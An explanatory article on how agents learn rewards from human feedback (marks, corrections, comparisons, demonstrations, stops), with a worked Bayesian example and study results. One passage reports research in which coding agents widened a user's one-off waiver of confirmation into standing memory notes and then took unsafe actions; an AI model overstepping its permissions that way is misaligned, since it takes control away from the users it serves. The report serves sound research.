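# Marking Important Moments versus Stating What Should Have Happened: What Each Teaches an Agent

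## What can a teacher tell an agent about its behaviour?

In machine learning, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action. Examples include a household robot and a language model working through a task. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that collects more reward. Somebody has to write the rule that calculates the reward, which is hard for most everyday tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the household robot as a case where no suitable rule is obvious. Even a rule that is nearly right can produce bad behaviour, because agents find ways to collect reward without doing what was intended. Alternatively, a person can watch the agent and react, and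 the agent can work out from the reactions what the person wants.

A teacher can react to an agent's behaviour by pointing to the moment that mattered, saying what should have happened instead, picking the better of two attempts, or doing the task herself. Each reaction gives the agent different information, and the agent can misread any of them.

Suppose a robot carries a tray of full glasses from the kitchen to the dining table. It crosses the living-room rug at top speed, passes within a few centimetres of a vase on a low stand, and puts the tray down without spilling anything. Its owner, who has been watching, objects.

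The sequence of situations and actions in that one attempt is a trajectory, or less formally a run. It is written τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_H), where each s is a situation and each a is the action the agent took in it. For a language model, the trajectory is the text it wrote. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, here something close to "shortest route, full speed". The intended reward is the scoring of behaviour that would match what the owner wants. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses the term to separate what people want from any reward they manage to write down. The robot cannot observe the intended reward and has to infer it. The owner's frown could mean that she dislikes wheels on the rug, speed with full glasses, anything that comes near the vase, or only speed near the vase.

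### Four ways to object

A teacher can press a button, or say "there", just as a robot passes a vase. This is an importance mark. She is telling the robot that this stretch of the run mattered, but not which aspect of it mattered or what the robot should have done. The robot can't tell from the mark alone whether the moment was good or bad, and has to get that from her tone or from a verdict on the whole run. For this reason Kaufmann and colleagues class importance labels as supplementary feedback, which cannot teach a reward on its own. They describe a typical use by Guan and colleagues, in which people compared two pieces of behaviour and also marked the parts of the image that bore on their choice. The learner could then assume that random changes to the rest of the image would not have affected that choice. A mark helps with credit assignment, which means working out which part of a trajectory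 caused its good or bad outcome. Jeon and colleagues also described a hypothetical form of feedback called credit assignment, in which a person picks out the best segment of a run.

A correction supplies the missing alternative. The owner says "you should have gone round the other side of the stand", or she takes hold of the robot and pushes it away from the vase. Either way, she is saying that the changed run is better than the one she saw. She doesn't say why, and the changed run usually differs from the original in several ways. It passes farther from the vase, but it is also longer and may stay off the rug.

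Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, tested how much this matters. In their simulated scene, a laptop stood beside a cup, and the robot arm had to learn to avoid only the laptop. From examples of moving the arm away, none of the four models they compared learned that the laptop was the reason, and all of them assigned a high penalty to the area where the two objects had stood. The researchers then kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop, so that only the laptop could explain the change. One of the four models then learned something close to the true preference. The researchers generated the feedback themselves, so the result concerns how much information such corrections hold and doesn't show how ordinary users would behave.

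A teacher can also intervene by taking control during a run. Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish an intervention from a correction made afterwards, because an intervention cuts the original run short and the agent can only estimate how it would have ended.

For a comparison, the owner sees two trajectories, say today's run and a slower one from yesterday, and picks yesterday's. She has said only that she prefers it to today's, and she may find both unacceptable. If the runs also took different routes, she has not said whether speed or route decided her choice, and her choice gives no information about features the runs share. Comparisons are easier to give than numerical ratings, and people give them more consistently, but Kaufmann and colleagues note that each one conveys little information, which leaves the learner prone to crediting the wrong cause.

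Finally, the owner can pick up the tray and carry it herself. With this demonstration, she asserts that the whole run is a good example and implies that it is about as good as any other run she might have shown. A demonstration covers far more of the task than a push on the arm, but the robot cannot tell her deliberate choices from her incidental ones. She may have walked round the rug to spare it, or because her slippers catch on it. She also hasn't told the robot what was wrong with its own attempt. Kaufmann and colleagues add that somebody has to be able to do the task well, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

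Jeon and colleagues model all such feedback as a person's choice among options. They compared three of these kinds of feedback in a small grid world with a rug and a goal, where a reward function consisted of three weights: one for going on the rug, one for getting it dirty and one for reaching the goal. They asked which reward functions remained possible after each piece of feedback, assuming the teacher never errs.

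- One comparison ruled out every reward function that favours going on the rug. It gave no information about the goal, because both runs ended there.
- One demonstration ruled out those too, along with the ones that favour dirt or count the goal as bad. Among the runs the person could have shown instead, some grazed the rug and some never reached the goal.
- One correction did almost as much as the demonstration, but it too was uninformative about the goal, since every corrected run still finished there.

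So the same act by the teacher can reveal more or less depending on the alternatives the agent takes her to have passed over.

### What happened and what did not

Feedback is usually called factual if it is about something that happened ("You went too close to the vase") and counterfactual if it is about something that did not ("You should have gone round"). The literature does not always draw the line between them in the same place.

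In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers and sorted feedback along nine dimensions. One of these, "target actuality", is whether the feedback is about something the person observed or something hypothetical. In their example, which also involves a household robot, "You made the carpet wet when placing the mop over it" has an observed target, while "You should walk around it to avoid dripping water" has a hypothetical one. Formally, observed targets come from runs that the agent's own policy produced, while hypothetical targets can come from any possible behaviour, including runs the agent would never have produced.

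Metz and colleagues class corrections as observed rather than hypothetical, along with critique and preferences, because a correction responds to something the agent did. They also say that a person giving a correction must imagine a sequence of actions, or a preferred end state, that did not occur. These statements are compatible because the first is about what the teacher responds to and the second is about what she supplies. For example, the owner responds to a real pass by the vase and supplies an imagined detour.

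Here, "factual" and "counterfactual" describe what the teacher supplies. An importance mark is factual, while a correction is counterfactual even though a real event prompted it. A comparison is factual when both runs took place. If one run is the teacher's improved version of the other, the comparison amounts to a correction, and Jeon and colleagues point out that an agent can treat such an improvement as an ordinary comparison. Demonstrations are harder to classify because the owner really did carry the tray, but the robot did not. The taxonomy puts them under hypothetical. They are counterfactual relative to the agent's own behaviour, though unlike a correction they need not refer to any particular run.

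When the owner presses a button fourteen seconds into the run, she marks a moment that the robot has on record, give or take her reaction time. If she instead tells it to "go round", the robot must first construct the run she is describing, and it may construct a different one from the one she had in mind. But this also lets her tell it about behaviour it would never have found by itself.

### Two ways to learn the wrong lesson

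An agent misgeneralizes when it behaves well in situations where it received feedback but badly in others, because it learned something other than what the teacher meant. This can happen even when the feedback is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain that two rules can fit the training situations equally well but lead to different behaviour in a new one. Which rule the agent learns depends on chance and on the learning method's built-in biases. The paper reserves the term "goal misgeneralization" for agents that stay competent in the new situation but use that competence for the wrong goal, not for agents that get stuck.

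Suppose the vase always stands at the far end of the rug, and the owner has taught the robot to slow down there when it carries a full tray. Then she moves the vase to the hall. If the robot learned "slow down at the end of the rug", it learned the wrong feature and now speeds past the vase. If it learned "slow down", it passes the vase slowly, as she would wish, but it applies a sound lesson too widely, because it also moves slowly along an empty corridor to fetch a towel.

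The best-known example of an agent learning the wrong feature comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, which was exactly what the designers wanted to reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still steered skilfully past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It sometimes touched the coin only because the coin lay in its path. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59% of the test levels, against 55.5% for a baseline agent.

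Langosco and colleagues also found that behaviour improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why such rare cases matter so much. Let α be the share of training situations in which the true goal and a stand-in for it, such as "go to the end", require different behaviour. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and training may stop once the average score is within ε of the best possible. A policy that always pursues the stand-in loses at most α on average, so it counts as good enough if α is no larger than ε. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and training may not find it.

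It is also hard to predict which feature an agent will learn to pursue. In a second experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line was given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, preferring colour to shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. The agents' preferences from a first round of training also persisted through a second round with a different goal, so earlier training can affect what an agent learns from later training.

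The other fault, applying a lesson too widely, appears in a small game that Shah and colleagues devised. The agent earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. One agent trained only on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, so gathering shields made sense. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on games of 100 steps, long enough to include some time without monsters, did not make this mistake.

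Language models also apply plain instructions too broadly. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) found that models given feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" in their prompt also changed their behaviour where the feedback did not apply. The researchers reduced this by 30% by training the model both on cases where the feedback applies and on similar-looking cases where its behaviour should stay the same.

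The problem persists in much stronger models. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told an agent during a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, that it didn't need to keep asking for confirmation. The agent wrote itself a note for later sessions. With that note loaded, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in 66 to 81% of simulated high-stakes episodes, depending on the type of task, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 35 to 58%. Without the note, the rates were below 1%.

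Much of the widening happened when the notes were written. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than what the user had said, typically because "no need to check with me" about one file had become a standing rule. But when Liang and colleagues gave the two models the original conversation instead of the note, so that they could see the user's exact words and how trivial the chore was, the models still acted unsafely at rates of 10 to 60%.

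## How does a piece of feedback become evidence about what the teacher wants?

A reward function scores trajectories but has no score for a frown, a push on the arm or the words "you should have gone round", so an agent needs a rule that connects such feedback to the reward before it can learn from it. Jeon and colleagues treat feedback as a choice among options, and assume that the teacher tends to choose options that the intended reward scores highly. The agent can then infer the reward from her choice. They call feedback that fits this pattern a reward-rational choice.

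### From a choice to a belief about the reward

The agent starts with the choice set C, the options it assumes the teacher chose from. When the owner compares two runs, the options are those two runs. When she switches the robot off, the options are implicit, but she could have let it carry on, and the robot can learn from the fact that she didn't. Implicit sets are easy to get wrong, and *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) found that some wrong sets change the inferred reward and the resulting behaviour, while others do no harm on average.

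The agent also needs a grounding, ψ, which translates each option c into behaviour that the reward can score. Usually ψ(c) is a single trajectory. If an option is vague, as a spoken instruction often is, ψ(c) can be a set of trajectories with a probability for each, and the agent uses their average reward.

The probability that the teacher picks option c, if her intended reward is r, is then

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

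where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The bottom line is the same for every option and only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so people often write the rule as P(c | r) ∝ exp(β · r(ψ(c))). The odds between any two options depend only on the difference in their rewards. If β is 1 and one option is worth 2 more than another, the teacher is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to pick it. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she picks the best option more and more reliably.

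Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form with the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for a good enough option without searching for the best one. Suppose we know only that the teacher's choices fall short of the best option by ε on average. Many patterns of choice would fit. The formula above is the one with the greatest entropy, meaning that it builds in no further assumptions, and each ε corresponds to exactly one β. This gives a designer a reason to use the formula when she knows nothing else about the teacher, but it doesn't show that people choose this way.

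Once the agent can say how likely each choice is under each candidate reward, it applies Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) = P(c | r) · P(r) / Σ P(c | r′) · P(r′),

where P(r) is its belief before the feedback and the sum runs over all candidate rewards r′. A candidate gains support if it made the teacher's choice likely, compared with how likely the other candidates made it. For several pieces of feedback the agent multiplies the values of P(c | r) together, each with its own choice set, grounding and β. That step assumes that the pieces are independent once the reward is fixed. The assumption fails if the teacher was also free to decide which kind of feedback to give, because that decision is evidence too.

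If the teacher never errs, β goes to infinity and the probabilities turn into inequalities. The agent infers from her choice c\* that r(ψ(c\*)) ≥ r(ψ(c)) for every option c in the set, and it discards any reward function that violates one of these inequalities. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use this form for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(τ) = w · Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) totals features such as time on the rug and w holds their weights. Every piece of feedback then has the form w · (Φ(τ⁺) − Φ(τ⁻)) ≥ 0, where τ⁺ is the run the teacher favoured and τ⁻ is one she passed over. Each inequality divides the space of weights with a flat boundary and rules out one side. The remaining weights form the feasible reward region, whose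 volume measures how much the agent still doesn't know.

Jeon and colleagues followed such a region as it shrank. A simulated robot arm had to weigh efficiency against its distance from a table and from a person, with 1,371 candidate settings of the three weights. The first feedback, a hand-written reward, gave good motion in two training scenes, but so did many other settings, and some of those took the arm too close to the table or the person in two new scenes. The teacher then improved an inefficient path that stayed close to the table, which ruled out the settings that put closeness to the table ahead of efficiency. After one comparison between two other paths, every remaining setting gave the right motion in all four scenes.

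### What the teacher could have done instead

When the teacher compares two runs, the choice set is those two runs, and the grounding maps each run to itself. The formula then reduces to P(τ₁ | r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)))), an S-shaped curve that equals one half when the runs have equal reward.

A demonstration needs no translation either, but its choice set contains every trajectory the teacher could have produced. This makes it strong evidence but also makes the sum in the formula very long. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) avoids this sum by treating each demonstration as a comparison with random behaviour, which worked better in its experiments than comparing it with other imperfect runs. Chance adds another difficulty. The owner can decide where to put her foot but not whether she slips, so she never really chooses a whole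 trajectory. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) therefore models a demonstration as a series of choices between actions, with each action judged by the reward the person can expect to follow from it.

Corrections take more work to interpret. When a person pushes a robot arm, she is choosing among the pushes she could have given at that moment, not among whole trajectories. Jeon and colleagues therefore map the push to the trajectory that passes through the new position and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original, with the same start and end. The designer decides what "close" means. If it means that neighbouring points should shift by similar amounts, then pushing the middle of a five-point path 10 cm to the side shifts the points by 0, 5, 10, 5 and 0 cm. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical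 Corrections* (2021), the designer sets the shape and size of this bulge by hand, so the robot's estimate of what the person intended depends on those settings as well as on her push.

A robot could also respond to a push by changing only its current path, learning nothing about the reward. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) compares this policy with treating pushes as evidence about the reward. The robot that treated pushes as evidence needed fewer corrections before it followed the path the person wanted. In one example, a robot learned to avoid a laptop after four corrections.

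If the robot treats the teacher's complete improved run as an ordinary comparison, it concludes only that her run is better than its own. If it instead compares her push with all the pushes she could have given, it concludes that hers was about the best of them, which is a stronger but riskier conclusion.

If she corrects the robot in words, the options are the things she might have said, and each one corresponds to all the runs that fit it. A run in which the robot never leaves the kitchen fits "Keep off the rug." But an owner who wanted the robot to stay in the kitchen would have said so. The formula compares her words with the other things she could have said, so it gives that reading less weight.

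The human can press the robot's off button or do nothing. Doing nothing corresponds to the run the robot was about to complete, while pressing the button corresponds to the run so far, followed by standing still until time is up. A press is therefore evidence that standing still is better than what the robot was going to do. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) introduced this reading and concluded that a robot has an incentive to leave its off switch working if it is unsure of the objective and treats a press as evidence about it, provided the human is not too irrational.

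Praise and blame are also a pair of options. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) argues that people use them to judge how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual behaviour, so they should not simply be added to the reward as +1 and −1. An owner who is used to spilt drinks may praise a crossing that she would complain about a month later, once the robot has improved. Jeon and colleagues build this into the grounding, where praise stands for the run that took place and blame stands for the run she had expected. The robot can therefore infer from blame that some other run would have been better, but it may never have seen that run and has to guess what she had in mind.

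### Pointing as a choice of segment

The credit assignment feedback of Jeon and colleagues is the formal version of pointing. They made it up to show how a designer would add a new kind of feedback to the scheme. The teacher picks the best segment of k steps from a run of T steps. The choice set is every segment of that length, of which there are T − k + 1, and each segment stands for itself. The probability that she picks the segment starting at step i is

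P(i | r) = exp(β · r(segment i)) / Σ exp(β · r(segment j)),

with the sum over all starting points j. If she is picking the worst segment, β gets a minus sign.

Because every option comes from the same run, the teacher compares the parts of that run only with each other. Every run has a best and a worst segment, however good or bad it is overall. Adding the same amount to the reward of every step would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the robot can't learn from a mark whether the run as a whole was good.

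Related methods have the teacher judge every part of a run. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method by Cui and Niekum in which the robot shows a run and the person divides it into good and bad segments. She has to recognise good behaviour but need not be able to produce it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025), the run is already divided, and the teacher gives each segment a thumbs up or thumbs down. The probability of a thumbs up rises with that segment's total reward, regardless of the other segments. The teacher can therefore give every segment of a hopeless run a thumbs down, which she could not do if she had to pick one segment.

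### One mark and one correction, worked through

Return to the robot with the tray and divide its run into four steps. It leaves the kitchen, crosses the rug at speed, passes the vase at speed and puts the tray down. Three explanations of the owner's frown start out equally likely, each with a probability of one third:

- R, the rug is bad: rewards 0, −2, 0, 0.
- V, the vase is bad: rewards 0, 0, −2, 0.
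- S, speed is bad: rewards 0, −2, −2, 0.

Let β be 1. First, the owner marks step 2 as the worst. Because she is picking the worst step, each step gets a weight of exp(−reward), which is 1 for a harmless step and e² ≈ 7.39 for a bad one. Under R, the weights are 1, 7.39, 1 and 1, so she marks step 2 with probability 7.39/10.39 = 0.711. Under V, step 3 has the large weight, so the probability is 1/10.39 = 0.096. Under S, steps 2 and 3 are equally bad, so the probability is 7.39/16.78 = 0.440. Dividing each probability by their sum, 1.248, gives the robot's new beliefs, which are 0.57 for R, 0.08 for V and 0.35 for S.

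Suppose she gives a correction instead. At step 2 she can leave the run unchanged, send the robot round the rug at speed, or have it take the same path slowly, and she says "same path, slowly". The other steps don't change, so their rewards cancel and only step 2 counts. Under R, the three options are worth −2, 0 and −2, and she picks the slow one with probability e⁻²/(1 + 2e⁻²) = 0.107. Under V, the options are equally good, so she picks it one time in three. Under S, they are worth −2, −2 and 0, and she picks it with probability 1/(1 + 2e⁻²) = 0.787. Dividing each probability by their total, 1.227, gives 0.09 for R, 0.27 for V and 0.64 for S.

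If she does both, the robot multiplies the two probabilities for each explanation and divides by the new total.

| | R (rug) | V (vase) | S (speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of marking step 2 | 0.711 | 0.096 | 0.440 |
| Belief after the mark alone | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Probability of choosing "same path, slowly" | 0.107 | 0.333 | 0.787 |
| Belief after the correction alone | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
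| Belief after both | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.76 |

The mark is evidence about where the problem occurred, so it nearly eliminates the vase, which the robot had not yet reached. It leaves the rug more likely than speed, because a teacher who minded speed could just as well have marked step 3. The correction helps identify the cause, because a teacher who minded the rug would be very unlikely to send the robot back over it slowly. If the teacher never errs, the mark contradicts only V and the correction contradicts only R, so only S satisfies both sets of inequalities.

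This depends on the correction changing one thing at a time. Suppose the owner had said "go round the rug, slowly", and the only alternative was to leave the run unchanged. The new step is worth 0 under both R and S, and the old one is worth −2 under both, so each gives her choice a probability of 0.881. The robot then assigns probabilities of 0.39 to R, 0.39 to S and 0.22 to V. Adding the two single changes to the list of options doesn't help, because R and S still give her choice the same probability. If she also marks step 2, only the mark distinguishes R from S, and it favours the rug.

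### What the result depends on

In the example, the owner could correct the run only at a fixed step. Suppose she can now correct it at either step, so that her options are no change, round the rug, slowly over the rug, wide of the vase, or slowly past the vase. If she chooses "slowly over the rug", the robot believes S with probability 0.70, and R and V with 0.15 each. V's probability is nearly half lower than it was after the same correction at a fixed step. An owner who minded the vase would probably have used her one correction there, so her choice of where to correct gives the robot some of the information that a mark would.

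The robot also needs to know whether a mark means best or worst. If it can't tell which the owner meant by marking step 2, and gives the two readings equal weight, it ends up with 0.45 for R, 0.25 for V and 0.30 for S, and loses much of what it would have learned from the mark.

People also may not judge a moment on its own. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a model in which a person values part of a run by the rewards in it plus those she expects afterwards. Suppose the owner marks steps this way and expects the run to continue as it did. Under V, step 2 now looks as bad as step 3, since it leads straight to the vase. Marking step 2 then gives 0.36 for R, 0.26 for V and 0.38 for S, little changed from one third each. Whether the same button press is good evidence about the place or close to worthless therefore depends on the model of the teacher.

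What a robot learns from being switched off depends on which alternatives it assumes the person had. Say the owner presses the off button after step 1, and standing still carries no penalty. If her only alternative was not to press it, the robot assigns probabilities of 0.32 to R, 0.32 to V and 0.36 to S, because all three explanations predict trouble ahead. Ghosal and colleagues instead model a stop as a choice among all the moments when the person could have stopped the run, which gives 0.35, 0.22 and 0.43. The probability of V is lower because an owner worried only about the vase could have waited one more step.

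The remaining setting is β. If the rug really is the problem, an owner with β = 1 will still choose "same path, slowly" about one time in nine. A robot that uses her actual β lowers its belief in R from 0.33 to 0.09 after that choice. A robot that wrongly assumes β = 3 lowers it to 0.002 and will need much more feedback to recover. Ghosal and colleagues proved that when a teacher picks an option worth d less than the best one, the probability the agent assigns to her choice under the true reward is at most exp(−βd), so its support for the truth falls exponentially with the β it assumes. Assuming too low a β is safer, because if the teacher never errs, the true reward stays among the best-supported candidates, though the agent is less sure of it than it could be.

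Researchers had usually fixed β at 1 or some other convenient number. Ghosal and colleagues estimated it by asking people for feedback on a reward they had been told and measuring how often they chose well. In a study with seven people in a grid world, they made demonstrations hard by making the controls slippery. The estimated β led to better inferences from those demonstrations than β = 1 did, but it made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. In simulations, estimating β did not help when teachers were systematically too optimistic about what would happen, because no single β describes that kind of mistake.

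### How much one piece of feedback can carry

The number of options limits how much the agent can learn from a choice. In information theory, one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits. For a run of eight steps with four possible actions at each step, the limits are as follows.

| Feedback | Options | Limit in bits |
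|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two runs | 2 | 1 |
| Mark on one step | 8 | 3 |
| Mark on one step, plus a different action for it | 8 × 3 = 24 | about 4.6 |
| Good-or-bad verdict on every step | 2⁸ = 256 | 8 |
| Demonstration | 4⁸ = 65,536 | 16 |

Naming an alternative action adds only log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of information to the mark, because three other actions were available at that step. With a hundred possible actions, it would add 6.6 bits, more than the mark itself carries. The difference is even larger for a language model, which chooses each word from tens of thousands.

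An agent cannot get around these limits by processing the feedback more cleverly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that if a designer sends an agent a k-bit message about the true reward, the reward function the agent builds from it contains at most k bits of information about the true reward. They use this bound to argue that, under certain conditions, a highly capable agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes would need an impractically long message to be safe.

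The agent usually learns far less about the reward than the limit allows. The mark in the worked example was a choice among four steps, with a limit of 2 bits, but it conveys only 0.26 bits averaged over the three explanations. Some of the shortfall comes from the teacher's mistakes, but even a teacher who never erred would convey only 0.67 bits. She would not mark step 1 or step 4 under any of the explanations, so two of the four options go unused. If speed is the problem, she chooses between steps 2 and 3 at random, so the robot learns nothing from which of the two she marks. The correction, a choice among three options with a limit of 1.58 bits, conveys 0.33 bits on average, or 0.86 from a perfect teacher.

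The same is true of verdicts on segments. A thumbs down carries a full bit of information only if a thumbs up was equally likely. If a segment was so bad that nobody would have approved of it, the verdict adds almost nothing, and the agent still doesn't know how bad it was. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) lets the learning algorithm choose where to divide each run, because both the number of segments and their boundaries can affect what it learns.

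Demonstrations can fall furthest short of the maximum information they could provide. When the owner carries the tray herself, many of the 65,536 possible runs would have suited her equally well, and most of the 16 bits may only identify which of these she happened to take. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative kind of feedback when the simulated teacher was reliable, but that comparisons were more informative when she was not, even with the same β for both. An unreliable teacher who chooses from a huge set of options will often choose one that is irrelevant to what the agent still needs to learn. A comparison gives her only two options, and the agent can pick a pair that is relevant.

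More feedback doesn't always reveal what the teacher wants. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that in some environments two reward functions call for different behaviour but give the same result for every comparison of summed reward. No number of such comparisons can distinguish them, even if the teacher never makes a mistake. Larian and colleagues reach a similar result for a single environment, where several reward functions can still fit unlimited feedback. Some of that ambiguity goes away only when the teacher gives feedback in a second environment with different dynamics.

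## Which kind of feedback teaches most for a given effort?

How much an agent learns from a kind of feedback depends on how many pieces the teacher gives and on the environment. Larian and colleagues measured this for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. They assume that the teacher makes no mistakes, that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and that the agent knows what those features are.

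With two features, the feasible reward region is a wedge of a disc, and it gets thinner as the feedback rules out more weights.

### A few pieces of feedback, or an unlimited supply

The researchers first gave the agent five randomly chosen pieces of feedback of a single kind, in a small grid with two types of cell. They then worked out what the agent would still not know if the teacher could give unlimited feedback of that kind. The kinds of feedback ranked differently in the two cases.

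| Feedback | What each piece compares | Rank with five pieces | Rank with unlimited pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The teacher's action with every other action, at each step | 1 | 3 |
| Comparison | Any run with any other run | 2 | 1 |
| Correction | The changed run with the original, from the same start | 3 | 2 |
| Emergency stop | Standing still with carrying on along the same run | 4 | 4 |

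Rank 1 means the smallest remaining region. Demonstrations do well at first because each one supplies many inequalities, while a single piece of any other kind of feedback supplies one. If a run has eight steps and four possible actions at each step, the teacher passes over three actions per step, which gives up to 24 inequalities.

But demonstrations show only the best behaviour. The robot can watch the owner carry the tray slowly round the rug any number of times and never learn whether she would rather it crossed the rug or brushed past the vase. It needs to know this when something blocks the good route. A comparison between two bad runs would teach it her preference, and so would a correction that turned the worse run into the less bad one.

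Corrections come second to comparisons in the long run because the two runs in a correction must start from the same place. A comparison can also be between a run that starts in the kitchen and one that starts in the hall. This is the only long-run advantage of comparisons over corrections, and it disappears if every run has the same starting point.

Stopping the robot provides the least varied feedback, because the halted run and the run it replaces are identical up to the stop and differ only in features found along that one path. If the robot was nowhere near the rug, the stop teaches it nothing about the rug.

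Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons leave a smaller region than unlimited feedback of any other single kind. The inequalities from the other kinds are all special cases of comparisons, so comparisons can't do worse. They do strictly better if at least one comparison rules out something that the other kind leaves open. The ranking of the other three kinds comes from the example grid, not from the proofs.

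Reaching the limit also takes a lot of feedback. The researchers repeated the measurement with budgets of between one and 20 pieces of feedback, drawing 100 random samples for each. Demonstrations left the smallest region at every budget, and a single one was enough to reduce it to a narrow wedge. Comparisons came close at 15 to 20 pieces. Corrections and stops levelled off at much larger regions than either, because new pieces cut in much the same directions as earlier ones.

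All of these results count pieces of feedback, not minutes of the teacher's time. Suppose a demonstration takes two minutes and conveys 4 bits, while a comparison takes ten seconds and conveys half a bit. The demonstration conveys more per piece, but the comparison conveys 3 bits per minute to the demonstration's 2. Jeon and colleagues note that a designer can easily account for this time when deciding what to ask for. Ghosal and colleagues left time and mental effort out of their experiments and list them as future work. The ranking for a few pieces of feedback is therefore a ranking by effort only if the pieces take about the same time to give.

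### When a stop teaches more than a comparison

Stops came last in both rankings, but in one of the larger tests, the agent learned a better reward from stops than from comparisons when Larian and colleagues drew feedback at random. The test used a grid world with patches of lava, where standing on lava had a weight of −8, being next to it −2, distance from the goal −1 and each step −0.05.

Stops taught more than comparisons because the simulated teacher tended to halt the agent just before it entered the lava, so most stops concerned lava, the feature that mattered most. Two randomly chosen runs rarely differed in how much lava they touched, which made many comparisons uninformative.

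This is the study's closest evidence on importance marks. Larian and colleagues did not test marking a segment, but a stop resembles a mark because the teacher chooses the moment. Unlike with a mark, the agent also learns from a stop that standing still would have been better than going on. The lava result suggests that a teacher's choice of moment can be worth more than a richer kind of feedback about randomly chosen behaviour. It does not show how much of the benefit would remain if the teacher only marked the moment.

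The advantage also depends on the comparisons being random. When the researchers chose the feedback carefully, comparisons in the lava worlds left no regret, meaning the agent earned as much reward as the best possible behaviour would, while stops left an average regret of 0.188.

### Why one environment may not be enough

Even unlimited feedback can leave the reward ambiguous if it all comes from one environment. Suppose the intended reward is −1 for each step on the rug and −2 for each step near the vase. The vase stands in the middle of the rug, so every step on the rug is also near the vase, and vice versa, and each such step scores −3. A wrong reward of +1 for the rug and −4 for the vase also gives −3. Every possible run in this house therefore scores the same under both rewards, so no demonstration, comparison, correction or stop there can show which one is intended.

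Then the owner moves the vase to the hall. One route now has three steps on the rug and none near the vase, and another has one step near the vase and none on the rug. Under the intended reward, these routes score −3 and −2, so the robot should take the route near the vase. Under the wrong reward, they score +3 and −4, so the robot drives over the rug.

The theorem of Larian and colleagues generalises this. It concerns the differences in features between pairs of runs. If a second environment allows a difference that no combination of the differences possible in the first can produce, then some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first environment and fails in the second. The proof uses a direction in which the weights can change without affecting any score difference in the first environment. Moving the weights far enough in that direction reverses a preference in the second.

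To see how much the layout matters, the researchers generated 200 small grids with two types of cell and worked out which rewards fitted all the optimal demonstrations in each. Some layouts left only a narrow range of possible rewards, while others left a much wider one. The order of environments can also matter. In one pair of grids, a reward learned in the first always worked in the second, but a reward learned in the second could fail in the first.

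A teacher who can put in only limited effort therefore has to choose where to teach as well as what kind of feedback to give. Larian and colleagues wrote an algorithm that makes both choices. It lists every distinct inequality that feedback in the training environments could supply, then repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most inequalities not yet covered. It then picks individual pieces of feedback from those environments in the same way.

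They tested the algorithm on 50 ordinary grid worlds and 50 lava worlds, holding out ten of each for the final test, and repeated everything with ten random seeds. For comparison, a second teacher gave the same number of pieces of feedback, chosen at random. In the ordinary grids, the algorithm's choices gave zero regret on the held-out environments for all four kinds of feedback, while random teaching did worse every time. In the lava worlds, the algorithm's regret was close to zero, and regret under random teaching was again higher.

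The kinds of feedback still differed in how many environments they needed:

| Feedback | Ordinary grids | Lava worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Comparison | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| Correction | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Emergency stop | 5.8 | 12.0 |

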